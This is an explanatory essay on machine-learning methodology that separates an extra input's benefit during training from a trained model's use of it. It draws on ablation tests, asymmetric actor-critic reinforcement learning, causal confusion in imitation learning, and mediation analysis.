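# Benefiting from information and using it: how to tell what a trained model relies on

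## Two questions about an input, and the tests that answer them

Researchers in machine learning often train a model with an extra input, such as a picture beside a sentence for translation or a short forecast of the next second of a game, and then ask what the input does for the model. One question is whether a model trained with the input scores higher than one trained without it. Another is whether the trained model behaves differently when the content of the input changes. Each question needs its own experiment, and the answer can be yes to one and no to the other.

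Suppose an agent is trained to play a chase game in a maze, with a sensor that gives its opponent's direction. It wins 70% of its games. A second agent, trained the same way but without the sensor, wins 60%. The experimenter then replaces the first agent's sensor readings with readings from other games, without retraining it, and it still wins 69%.

The agent trained with the sensor won ten more games in a hundred than the agent trained without it, but scrambling its sensor readings after training led to only one fewer win. It would therefore be wrong to call the sensor worthless or to say that the agent wins by following it. These results also don't show whether the agent ignores its sensor, because scrambled readings might send it down different corridors that lead to victory about as often.

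### The parts of a trained agent

A neural network computes its output from its inputs using a large set of numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights, and the finished model keeps them fixed at their final values. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting, and the network's output is a *policy*, which gives the probability of each available action given what the agent observes. π(a | s, x) is the probability of action a when the agent observes s through its ordinary inputs and x through the extra one. After each action the environment returns a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the weights to favor policies that collect more reward over time. The *score* is the measure the experimenter uses to compare agents, here the share of games won.

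Many such agents have two parts, an *actor* that produces the policy and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. Training makes an action more probable when its outcome beats the critic's estimate. After training, only the actor chooses actions. An input that makes the critic's estimates more accurate can therefore produce a better actor, even if the actor hardly responds to that input. The actor and critic often share most of their layers. Jiang (2026), in *Using Action-Conditioned Lookahead in a Learned Game Policy*, studied an agent of this kind in the game Tank Trouble and pointed out that an extra input to the shared layers reaches both parts, so a gain from it does not show which part learned better.

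### Benefit and use

The *benefit* of an input is the difference in score between a model trained and tested with it and a comparison model trained without it:

$$\text{benefit} = S(M_{\text{with}}, x) - S(M_{\text{without}})$$

For the maze agent this is 70 − 60, or 10 percentage points. A *retraining ablation* measures it by training a new model without the input and comparing scores. The two training runs should otherwise match. Jiang started every variant of the Tank Trouble agent from the same saved weights, gave each the same number of further training steps, and filled the nine slots for the extra input with zeros in the comparison agents rather than removing them. The last precaution matters because an additional input channel can change a network's training even when it carries no information.

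A particular trained model *uses* an input if, with its weights fixed, its behavior changes when the content of the input changes. A *test-time intervention* tests this by changing or removing the input without retraining the model and observing whether its behavior changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, state the rule for the closely related case of removing an internal component. The experimenter may change only the component's value and must hold the rest of the model fixed, because the aim is to learn about that particular model.

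Statisticians have versions of both tests, and *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) sets their formulas side by side. Let ℓ be a loss, a measure of error in which lower is better, and let $\hat m$ be a model that predicts $y$ from several inputs. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) trains a second model, $\hat m_{-j}$, without input j:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(\hat m_{-j}(x_i^{-j}),\,y_i\big) - \ell\big(\hat m(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

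Conditional feature importance (CFI) keeps the original model and redraws the value of input j, so that $\tilde x_i$ matches $x_i$ everywhere else:

$$\text{CFI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(\hat m(\tilde x_i),\,y_i\big) - \ell\big(\hat m(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

Both tests subtract the full model's loss on real data from a second loss, which is either a newly trained model's loss or the full model's own loss on altered data.

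The two tests also need different kinds of repetition. Agents trained identically except for random starting values seldom score the same, so the evidence for a benefit grows with the number of training runs, which take a lot of compute. Jiang had three runs per variant. A test-time intervention on one agent needs only more games, though it may need many. Distinguishing 70% from 69% with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) takes about 17,000 games in each condition. With 1,000 games in each, the maze agent's one-point drop could easily be chance.

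### One word for both tests

Either experiment is usually called "ablation". According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the computer scientist Allen Newell named ablation testing in 1975 by analogy with similar studies in biology. In these tests, the experimenter removes a system's components one by one and evaluates what remains. That description doesn't specify whether the experimenter retrains the system after the removal. The paper also reports that before deep learning, language-processing researchers commonly ablated sets of features to explore which information their systems were using.

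The ambiguity has lasted. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) recommends ablating inputs both to find which parts are necessary for learning a task, a question about benefit, and to check that a trained model does not use parts it should ignore, a question about use. In *Explaining by Removing*, a catalogue of 26 methods that explain a model by removing its inputs, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) use "feature ablation" to mean training separate models, whereas Li and Janson use "ablation" to mean replacing a value while the trained model runs.

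The two tests can give very different results, as they did in a study of network parts rather than inputs. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, studied networks that label every position of a long sequence, such as a stretch of genome, and asked what the blocks that widen a network's view contribute. Removing the blocks from a trained network reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as training a network without them did on simulated genomes, and 16.1 times as much on real human ones. The blocks also contained layers that passed a summary of the whole sequence to every position. Removing them cut off part of that path, whereas a network trained without them still got the summary. Tian notes that "ablation" means removal from a trained network in interpretability research but retraining in papers that propose new architectures, and uses the word only for removal.

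The tests with and without retraining answer different questions, so neither can replace the other. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues for retraining because, without it, accuracy may fall either because information was lost or because the altered inputs are unlike the training data. One demonstration used a data set with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. When the useless features were removed first, performance without retraining fell relatively quickly. With retraining, it held steady until three quarters of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. But *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) objects that retraining evaluates the new model rather than the one that made the original predictions. If the original network responded to useless features,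 retraining hides that response.

The tests sometimes agree. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) compared three of them: redrawing an input to fit the remaining ones, dropping the input and training a new model, and redrawing the input before training a new model. For every model in the comparison, the three tests ranked the inputs in the same order, apart from random variation. However, tests that agree on the ranking can still disagree on the amounts, and the maze example depends on the amounts.

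### What to put in the input's place

A network with a sensor channel needs some number in that channel, so a test-time intervention must supply one. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the results of interventions inside networks depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, and that researchers often don't state these choices. Common replacements differ in how much of the original they preserve.

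| Substitute | What stays the same | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The size of the input | Its average level and all its variation |
| The average reading | The average level | All variation between cases |
| Random noise | The size, and the range if the experimenter matches it | Any pattern within a reading |
| The reading of another case (shuffling) | The overall distribution of readings, and the pattern within each | The link to the present case, including agreement with the other inputs |
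| A reading redrawn to fit the other inputs | The distribution and the agreement with the other inputs | Only what the input adds to them |
| A plausible but wrong reading | Everything except the content under test | The true content, with false content in its place |

Zeros are often not a neutral replacement for an input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about values inside a network, where there is no reason to expect zero to be a baseline for the model. In Jiang's game, the extra input is nine numbers between −1 and 1, one for each movement. A negative number predicts death, and a positive one grows with the distance from the nearest bullet. For an agent trained on those numbers, nine zeros would be a forecast that the tank survives every movement with a bullet on top of it. Zeros can stand for "no reading" only if the model was trained with zeros used that way.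 Covert and colleagues therefore treat models trained with missing inputs as a separate category.

An average may be just as odd. If the maze sensor reads −1 for left and +1 for right, its average is near 0, a direction the agent may never have met. Shuffling avoids this because every substituted reading is one that occurred. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls the equivalent procedure inside networks probably the most principled of the usual choices for this reason. But shuffling can make inputs conflict, as when the sensor points left while the camera shows the opponent on the right. Redrawing the reading to fit the other inputs removes the conflict, but it requires a good model of how the inputs go together, and Covert and colleagues describe the computation as challenging in practice. It is also a narrower test. If the camera already reveals the opponent, a reading redrawn to fit the camera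 will be nearly correct, and the agent's behaviour will hardly change however closely it follows the sensor.

A substitute can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the present case. Spoofing inserts false or incoherent information, which makes the model treat the case as a different one or pushes it into a state it never met in training. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that does the least damage. A constant carries no information about the individual case, so any further damage from another equally uninformative substitute must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences in which it has to supply the right one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as the average, and 17.7%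 as much as shuffling. Most of the damage measured by the older methods in this task therefore came from spoofing rather than missing information. These figures concern internal components and a single task, and substitutes for an input may cause less spoofing, but they are reason enough not to treat a large drop under zeros as a measure of an input's worth.

A false reading can be a good test of whether an agent uses its sensor. If the sensor reads "left" when the opponent is on the right, and the agent turns as it would for an opponent on the left, its behaviour follows the content of the reading. Replacing the reading with zeros might disrupt the agent's behaviour, but it would not show this. However, a false reading gives a poor estimate of how the agent would perform with no information, since being misled is usually worse than being uninformed. Shuffled readings partly share this problem.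 They are uninformative on average, but each looks genuine, so an agent that acts on them can score lower than one that never had a sensor.

### Behaviour can change while the score does not

Experimenters can record two things under a test-time intervention: how much the model's behaviour changes, and how much its score does. *Sensitivity* is the name for the change in behaviour. For an agent with a policy it is the expected distance between the action probabilities under the real input x and under the substitute x̃:

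$$\text{sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}_{s,x,\tilde x}\Big[\,d\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,x),\ \pi(\cdot \mid s,\tilde x)\big)\Big]$$

A common choice for d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$d(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \lvert p(a)-q(a)\rvert$$

The distance runs from 0, for identical policies, to 1, for policies with no action in common. If three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with the real reading and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the scrambled one, the distance is 0.1. The same formula applies to a language model, with next words in place of actions.

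When the substitute is random, it matters whether we measure the distance before or after averaging. Suppose the agent is equally likely to go left or right given the real reading, but is certain to go left given half the scrambled readings and certain to go right given the other half. Each scrambled reading changes the policy by 0.5, so the sensitivity is 0.5. If we averaged the scrambled policies before measuring the distance, we would get an even split again and a sensitivity of zero.

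Jiang reports total variation together with a simpler measure, the share of situations in which the most probable action changes. The two can disagree. A shift from 51–49 to 49–51 changes the most probable action with a total variation of only 0.02, while a shift from 95–5 to 60–40 has a total variation of 0.35 and leaves the most probable action the same. Average sensitivity also depends on which situations are included. If the maze sensor matters only at corners, in 2% of situations, and shifts the policy by 0.5 there, the overall sensitivity is 0.01, which looks negligible even though the sensor may decide games.

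A drop in score that exceeds chance is proof that behaviour changed, because identical behaviour in the same game earns the same score on average. The converse fails, as when an agent passes a pillar on the left or on the right according to its sensor and catches its opponent either way. There is a mathematical guarantee in one direction only. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, considered an agent that sees a false state while the game continues from the true one. They proved that the loss of expected reward is at most

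$$\alpha \cdot \max_{s}\max_{\hat s} d\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max\lvert R\rvert$$

where ŝ ranges over the false states allowed for s, R is the reward for one step, and γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. If no permitted falsehood moves the policy, none can lower the reward.

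The guarantee is loose, though. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can collect at most 100 in total, while α is about 19,800, so the bound is informative only if the largest distance in any situation is below about 0.005. A small average sensitivity is not enough. Small changes in single actions can also add up, since each alters the situations that follow, so Jiang's test of sensitivity, which compares action probabilities in stored situations, cannot replace a test in which the agent plays whole games with the altered input.

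### Four combinations, and what people say about them

Benefit and use can each be present or absent. Invented win rates for the maze agent show the possibilities:

| | With sensor, real readings | Same agent, scrambled readings | Do its actions change? | Trained without sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and use | 70% | 55% | Yes | 60% |
| Benefit without use | 70% | 70% | No | 60% |
| Use without benefit | 70% | 55% | Yes | 70% |
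| Neither | 70% | 70% | No | 70% |

An agent can benefit from a sensor without using it when the sensor improves the critic or steers early practice toward useful situations, and the actor ends up with habits that work without it. An agent can also use a sensor without benefiting from it when its other inputs contain the same information. For example, an agent with the sensor follows it, an agent without it learns to read the camera, and both win equally often. The opening example, with 70%, 69% and 60%, shows a benefit, but its row in the table depends on a measurement of sensitivity. If scrambling changes a third of the agent's actions, the agent uses its sensor, but wrong readings barely lower its score. If scrambling changes almost none, the case is close to benefit without use.

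Everyday statements about models do not distinguish these cases. "X helps" is a claim about benefit, which only a retraining ablation can support. "The model looks at X" is a claim about use. Testing it requires a test-time intervention, preferably with realistic substitutes, and a measure of behaviour as well as score. "The model needs X" can mean two things. It may mean that the finished model scores worse when X is missing or wrong, which a test-time intervention can show. It may also mean that no model could do the task as well without X. Even a retraining ablation is only partial evidence for this second claim, because a different training procedure might have closed the gap.

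The common claim that "the model knows X" usually rests on neither test. Researchers typically support it with a *probe*, a small separate model trained to read X from the network's internal values. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists information and use as separate criteria for saying that a network represents something. A probe can establish that the information is present, but the network uses it only if it is a cause of the model's behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Position* and check how well researchers keep to it. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers about the internals of models and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That count depends on how verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" are read, so it measures loose wording more than false results.

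Joshi and colleagues also distinguish claims about single cases. "The agent won this game because of its sensor" is a claim about what would have happened in that game if the sensor reading had been different. Testing it requires replaying the game with only the reading changed, holding the opponent's choices and every random event fixed. An average over thousands of games would not settle the claim, nor would a comparison with an agent that never had the sensor.

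## Two clear cases: benefit without use, and use without benefit

The maze agent's invented win rates showed how benefit and use could differ. Experiments with real agents have found both benefit without use and use without benefit. In some methods, the designer supplies information during training that the finished agent cannot read, and the agent scores higher than it would have without that information. In others, an agent that learns by imitating an expert comes to rely on an extra input and does worse than an agent that never had it.

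### A critic that receives what the actor cannot

Many agents train in a simulator and then work somewhere else. The simulator holds the full *state* of the world, such as the position of every object. The agent receives only partial observations and acts on its *history*, the record of what it has observed and done. Since the critic is used only during training, the designer can give it the state while the actor gets only the history. Researchers call this an *asymmetric actor-critic* method. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that such methods have contributed greatly to many recent successes of reinforcement learning.

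The finished agent has no input for the state, so it cannot use the state in the sense defined earlier, and any gain must come from training. In Jiang's Tank Trouble agent, however, the critic shares its extra input with the actor, so the agent may or may not use it.

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, set out how the state can affect an actor that never receives it. Their critic, V̂(h, s), estimates the reward still to come from history h and state s. Write v_t for its estimate at step t. After each action, the training program computes an error signal:

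$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, v_{t+1} - v_t$$

The first two terms are the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new situation. The last term is the estimate from before the action. A positive δ means that the action beat the critic's estimate, so training makes it more probable after that history, by moving the actor's weights θ in the direction

$$\delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

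A negative δ makes the action less probable. Training also adjusts the critic to reduce δ². The policy π takes only the history as input, and the state affects its training only through δ.

For example, in Heaven-Hell, one of their test tasks, the agent comes to a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and it can find out which is which only by visiting a priest beforehand. Suppose the reward is +1 for heaven and −1 for hell. If an agent that skipped the priest goes left and heaven is there, δ pushes the actor towards going left. If heaven is on the right in the next game, δ pushes it towards going right by the same amount. The actor cannot tell the two games apart, so the pushes cancel and it never learns heaven's location from the critic. But the critic can reward the visit to the priest. At the fork, the expected reward is +1 for an informed agent and 0 for an uninformed one,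 so while the agent still skips the priest in some games, a visit raises the critic's estimate and produces a positive δ.

For this the critic needs the history as well as the state. A common earlier variant gave it the state alone, and Baisero and Amato proved that this generally biases the actor's training. At the fork, such a critic cannot distinguish an informed agent from an uninformed one. If half the agents that arrive there are informed, it values both kinds at 0.5, and the visit to the priest earns no credit. A critic with both inputs has no such bias, because its values average out to the right one:

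$$\mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V^\pi(h, s)\big] = V^\pi(h)$$

Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, extended the result from the full state to any signal that depends on the state.

If the average is the same with or without the state, it is not obvious why the state should help. Baisero and Amato conjecture that it works as a ready-made summary of a long history, which the critic would otherwise have to learn to extract. They reject the explanation that the state adds information, because the correct update for the actor depends only on the value of the history. Ebi and colleagues note that among games with the same history, the state accounts for some of the differences in later reward, so the critic may have less noisy targets to learn from. Lambrechts and colleagues proved, for actors and critics of a simple linear form, that giving the critic the state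 removes the errors that arise when an agent with limited memory cannot tell different situations apart.

Baisero's *Role of State in Partially Observable RL* still describes the question as poorly understood and proposes controls for it. In one control, the critic receives a made-up state that fits the history as well as the true state does. If training goes equally well, the critic did not need the true state in particular.

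Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each setting. Only the agent whose critic had both history and state learned the two Heaven-Hell tasks. It also beat the agent with a history-only critic on three other tasks and matched it on the remaining three. The agent with a state-only critic did well on one task and failed or learned poor behaviour on the rest. So training-only information can determine whether an agent learns a task, but it doesn't always help, and its benefit can be lost with the wrong critic. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, the basic asymmetric method can need more training data than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

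Designers can also use the state to train an expert, then train the real agent to imitate it from observations alone. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) say this requires less computation than reinforcement learning without the state but has well-documented failures. One such failure could occur in Heaven-Hell, where an expert that already knows where heaven is has no reason to visit the priest, so the agent imitating it never learns to make the visit.

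### Learning to predict explanations

Training-only information can also reach the actor's own layers if the agent is trained to predict it. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, placed agents in a room with four objects and rewarded them for choosing the odd one out. That object might be the only green one, for example, while shapes, textures and positions came in pairs. Because of the pairs, the agent had to compare all four objects to find the right one.

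During training, some agents also learned to produce short texts. They were trained to describe an object's properties when they stood next to it, and to give a reason after a choice, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". A separate output produced the text from the same internal layers that fed the policy, so training on the text changed those layers too. The agents never received the explanations as input, and the tests involved no language.

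| Task | Trained to predict explanations | Trained without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Finding the relevant property by experiment, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Finding the relevant property by experiment, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

A random choice among four objects is right 25% of the time, so in three of the four tasks the agents without explanations had learned almost nothing. In the last two tasks, only one property mattered in each episode. The agent had three practice trials in which it could change an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which property mattered, followed by a final trial worth ten times as much. Each condition had only three to five training runs, but the gaps are far larger than the variation between runs.

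Lampinen and colleagues checked whether any extra training signal would have had the same effect. Explanations drawn at random from other situations gave no benefit. Explanations that fitted the room but not the agent's behaviour led to slower learning in the basic task and no learning in the experimenting tasks. Training the agent to reconstruct its input image, which supplies far more data at every step, was neither necessary nor sufficient.

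Explanations also determined which visible features the trained agent relied on. In another experiment, the correct object in training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could earn reward by using any of the three. The test then put each unique feature on a different object. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55.4% of the time, by shape 24.2% and by texture 15.4%. Agents that had learned to explain only one feature chose by that feature 95.5% of the time for colour, 87.5% for shape and 86.2% for texture. These agents didn't use explanations, since they had none to read, but explaining a feature in training changed how they used the image.

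The appendix reports that giving the agents the explanations as inputs instead did not help. Agents that had explanations as both inputs and targets did worse than those with targets alone, presumably because an agent can copy the text from input to output without learning anything about the task. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that an agent can more easily ignore an input than a target. Information that doesn't help as an input can therefore still help as a target.

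The benefit also depended on how hard the task was. When only position and colour could matter, the easiest features to learn, agents without explanations learned just as fast. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents trained to predict the true state of their environment. Predicting the state barely helped where reward alone had already taught the agent to track it, and helped more where the basic learning method failed.

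### When more information makes an imitator worse

*Behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a network to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed at that moment. The network then acts in the expert's place. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a danger of this method with two imagined driving networks. Model A receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only model B drives well on the road. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

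Such a network can look very accurate before it drives. Suppose the driver brakes five times in 1,000 frames of video, for many frames each time. A network that brakes whenever the light is already on disagrees with the driver only in the frames where braking starts or ends, so it matches the driver in 990 of the 1,000 frames. When the same network drives the car, only its own braking can switch the light on, so the light stays off and the network never brakes.

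To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in five control tasks: a car that must climb a hill (MountainCar), a one-legged robot (Hopper) and three Atari games, where the previous action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The comparison networks had the same design and the same demonstrations. In MountainCar and Hopper, they also received random noise in place of the previous action, to keep the number of inputs the same. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action earned less reward, and either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had a lower prediction loss than the comparison network but still played worse.

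They also cite a driving experiment by another group in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one network received the car's recent path and the other did not:

| | With path history | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

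Every driving measure is worse with the history, although the spreads for interventions and collisions overlap. Whether the history's benefit is positive or negative therefore depends on the score. It is positive when measured by prediction error and negative when measured by driving.

These comparisons involve separately trained networks, so they don't by themselves show that the finished network uses the extra input. The proposed remedy provides better evidence. It has two stages. The first trains a single network to act with any subset of its inputs:

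$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\big([X \odot G,\ G]\big)$$

Here X is the list of inputs and G is a list of zeros and ones of the same length. Multiplying them entry by entry (⊙) blanks out the inputs marked 0. The network also receives G, which distinguishes a blanked input from one that is actually zero. Training draws a new G at random each time, so the network learns a policy for every possible subset of the inputs.

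The second stage searches for the best subset with the weights fixed. The program runs the network for an episode with one G and records the total reward. It then fits a linear formula that predicts reward from the entries of G, and favours subsets with high predicted reward. In MountainCar and Hopper this took tens of episodes, and the chosen subset kept the true causes of the expert's actions and dropped the previous action.

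A baseline in the same experiments used the same random masking in training but left every input switched on when the network acted. It earned clearly less reward than the network with the chosen mask. This comparison is close to a test-time intervention, and blanked inputs had appeared throughout training. When the previous action is available, the network responds to it, and this lowers its reward.

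The search needs trials in the environment because the demonstrations alone are not enough to identify the causes. In MountainCar, the two inputs that guided the expert carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about its action. The previous action, which was not a real cause, carried 0.654 bits, more than the first of those inputs. Once de Haan and colleagues took the preceding time step into account, all three values fell below 0.03 bits.

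The remedy works best when each input stands for one separate factor. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145. For the Atari games, they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. A second version of the remedy uses an expert's labels for selected situations instead of rewards. It needed far fewer labels than DAgger, the standard method of asking an expert about situations the imitator gets into, but it did not work on the Atari games.

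Later researchers mostly addressed narrower versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with imitators that repeat the previous action. Knowing in advance that the previous action is the problem allows a simpler method that needs no trials in the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues choose which inputs to mask by varying the starting state of an episode, without asking the expert or measuring reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a true cause, and they apply it to two simple control tasks.

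According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), the problem remains unsolved. Driving networks given the car's speed learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and some robot controllers tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each case has so far needed its own fix or costly questions to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Researchers also disagree about the cause, and at least one group denies that causal confusion is involved and blames feedback, in which the imitator's own actions lead it into situations unlike the demonstrations. Either way, low error in predicting an expert's recorded actions is poor evidence that an extra input will help once the imitator is in control.

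### Do agents come to depend on lists of valid actions?

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language model agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one text environment, then tested them in four others. One training environment was BabyAI, a grid world and the only one of the five that lists the valid actions at every step. Training there raised the larger model's BabyAI score from 67.00 to 88.79, but its score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to the list. They say the agent gradually comes to depend on it, reasons less well over long tasks, and fails to choose valid actions where no list is available.

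Their other scores don't fit well with reading this as another case of harmful use. None of the other four environments supplies a list, yet the larger model improved slightly on two of them, and WebShop accounts for its entire average loss. After the same training, the smaller model rose from 15.30 to 28.36 on WebShop and fell from 13.19 to 4.50 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. BabyAI also differs from the other environments in much more than its list. Its tasks are short and require little knowledge of the world, so training there could teach habits that suit its grid but not WebShop.

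Xi and colleagues did not test their explanation separately. One test would be to remove the list in BabyAI, where everything else stays familiar to the trained agent. If the trained agent's performance fell much more than the untrained model's, that would suggest it depends on the list. Another test would be to train a second agent in BabyAI without the list and see whether it does better on WebShop than the first. Without such tests, the dependence is a conjecture, and the smaller model's improvement on WebShop is evidence against it.

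### Neither property implies the other

We cannot infer use from benefit, because in the cases of the asymmetric critic and the explanation targets, agents gained from information they could not read after training. Nor can we infer benefit from use, since the imitators responded to the previous action and would have done better without it. One sound counterexample is enough to refute each inference, so the open question about action lists does not affect the result.

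These cases are clear partly because they are extreme. Most extra inputs are present both during and after training, so a gain can come from better training, from the trained model using the input, or from both. Telling these apart takes further comparisons.

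## Splitting a gain into its parts

The maze agent wins 70% of its games with its sensor and 69% when the readings come from other games, while a comparison agent without a sensor wins 60%. Reading the sensor accounts for one point of that ten-point gain. The other nine could come from having real readings during training, or merely from having a sensor channel. To separate these two effects, the experimenter has to train a third agent whose channel holds scrambled readings throughout training.

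### Three differences that add up to the gain

Let V(a, b) be the average score of agents in one condition. The letter a stands for the input during training: 1 for the real input, 0 for an uninformative substitute. The letter b stands for the input during testing, with the same two values. V* is the average score of agents that have no such channel at all. For the maze, the win rates might be:

| | Tested with real readings | Tested with scrambled readings |
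|---|---|---|
| Trained with real readings | V(1,1) = 70 | V(1,0) = 69 |
| Trained with scrambled readings | V(0,1) = 65 | V(0,0) = 65 |

with V* = 60. If we take the whole gain, V(1,1) − V*, then subtract and add back the two scores in the right-hand column, we get

$$V(1,1)-V^* = \underbrace{[V(1,1)-V(1,0)]}_{\text{reading effect}} + \underbrace{[V(1,0)-V(0,0)]}_{\text{training effect}} + \underbrace{[V(0,0)-V^*]}_{\text{slot effect}}$$

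or 10 = 1 + 4 + 5. Each bracket changes one thing. The reading effect compares the same trained agents with and without real readings. The training effect compares agents that differ only in what their channel held during training, and the slot effect compares agents with an uninformative channel to agents with none.

The benefit of an input depends on the comparison model. A designer who wants to save the price of the sensor can leave it off the finished agent and fill the channel with old readings, which loses one point. Leaving the sensor out of training as well loses five points, and removing the channel altogether loses ten. Jiang's comparison agents in Tank Trouble kept the extra slots, filled with zeros, so the benefit Jiang measured corresponds to V(1,1) − V(0,0), which excludes any slot effect. For the maze agent, that difference would be five of the ten points.

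Equal gains can have very different parts. Imagine a second maze agent that learned to follow its sensor and never learned to track its opponent by camera. It also wins 70% with real readings, but only 50% with scrambled ones. If the other scores stay the same, its gain of 10 splits into a reading effect of 20, a training effect of −15 and a slot effect of 5. Because it trained on real readings, this agent plays worse without them than an agent that never had them.

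The equation holds for any four scores, so the parts adding up doesn't show that they are right. An error in one of the middle scores makes one part too large and another too small by the same amount. If scrambled readings mislead an agent as well as depriving it of information, V(1,0) falls, making the reading effect too large and the training effect too small. If a few unlucky training runs put V(0,0) at 63 instead of 65, two points move from the slot effect to the training effect.

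Chance also affects the parts unequally, because the training and slot effects compare agents from separate training runs and the reading effect does not. If repeated runs of the same setup produce scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A training effect of 4 points is then less than two standard errors from zero.

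### The trained weights as a mediator

This is a case of *mediation analysis*, a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally from 2001) illustrates the problem with a birth-control pill. The pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which promote clots. Because these two effects oppose each other, the pill's total effect may be small even if both are large.

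For the maze agent, the cause is supplying real readings in both training and testing, the mediator is the trained weights, and the outcome is the score. Real readings can raise the score indirectly, by leading training to better weights, or directly, by informing the agent while it plays. This analysis does not cover the slot effect, because the agents have a channel with or without real readings.

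In Pearl's notation, $Y_x$ is the outcome when we set the cause to x, $Z_x$ is the value the mediator then takes, and x* is a reference value of the cause. With real readings as x and scrambled ones as x*, the definitions become differences between the four scores:

| Effect | Definition | For the maze agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $E[Y_x]-E[Y_{x^*}]$ | V(1,1) − V(0,0) = 5 |
| Natural direct | $E[Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}]-E[Y_{x^*}]$ | V(0,1) − V(0,0) = 0 |
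| Natural indirect | $E[Y_{x^*,Z_x}]-E[Y_{x^*}]$ | V(1,0) − V(0,0) = 4 |

The natural direct effect is the gain from giving an agent real readings while it keeps the weights it learned from scrambled readings. The natural indirect effect is the gain from giving it the weights it would have learned from real readings while its readings stay scrambled.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 4, one short of the total. The missing point is the *interaction*:

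$$V(1,1)-V(1,0)-V(0,1)+V(0,0) = 70-69-65+65 = 1$$

The interaction term measures how much more an agent benefits from real readings if it trained on them than if it did not. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same expression for what the statistician Tyler VanderWeele calls mediated interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* points out that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general.

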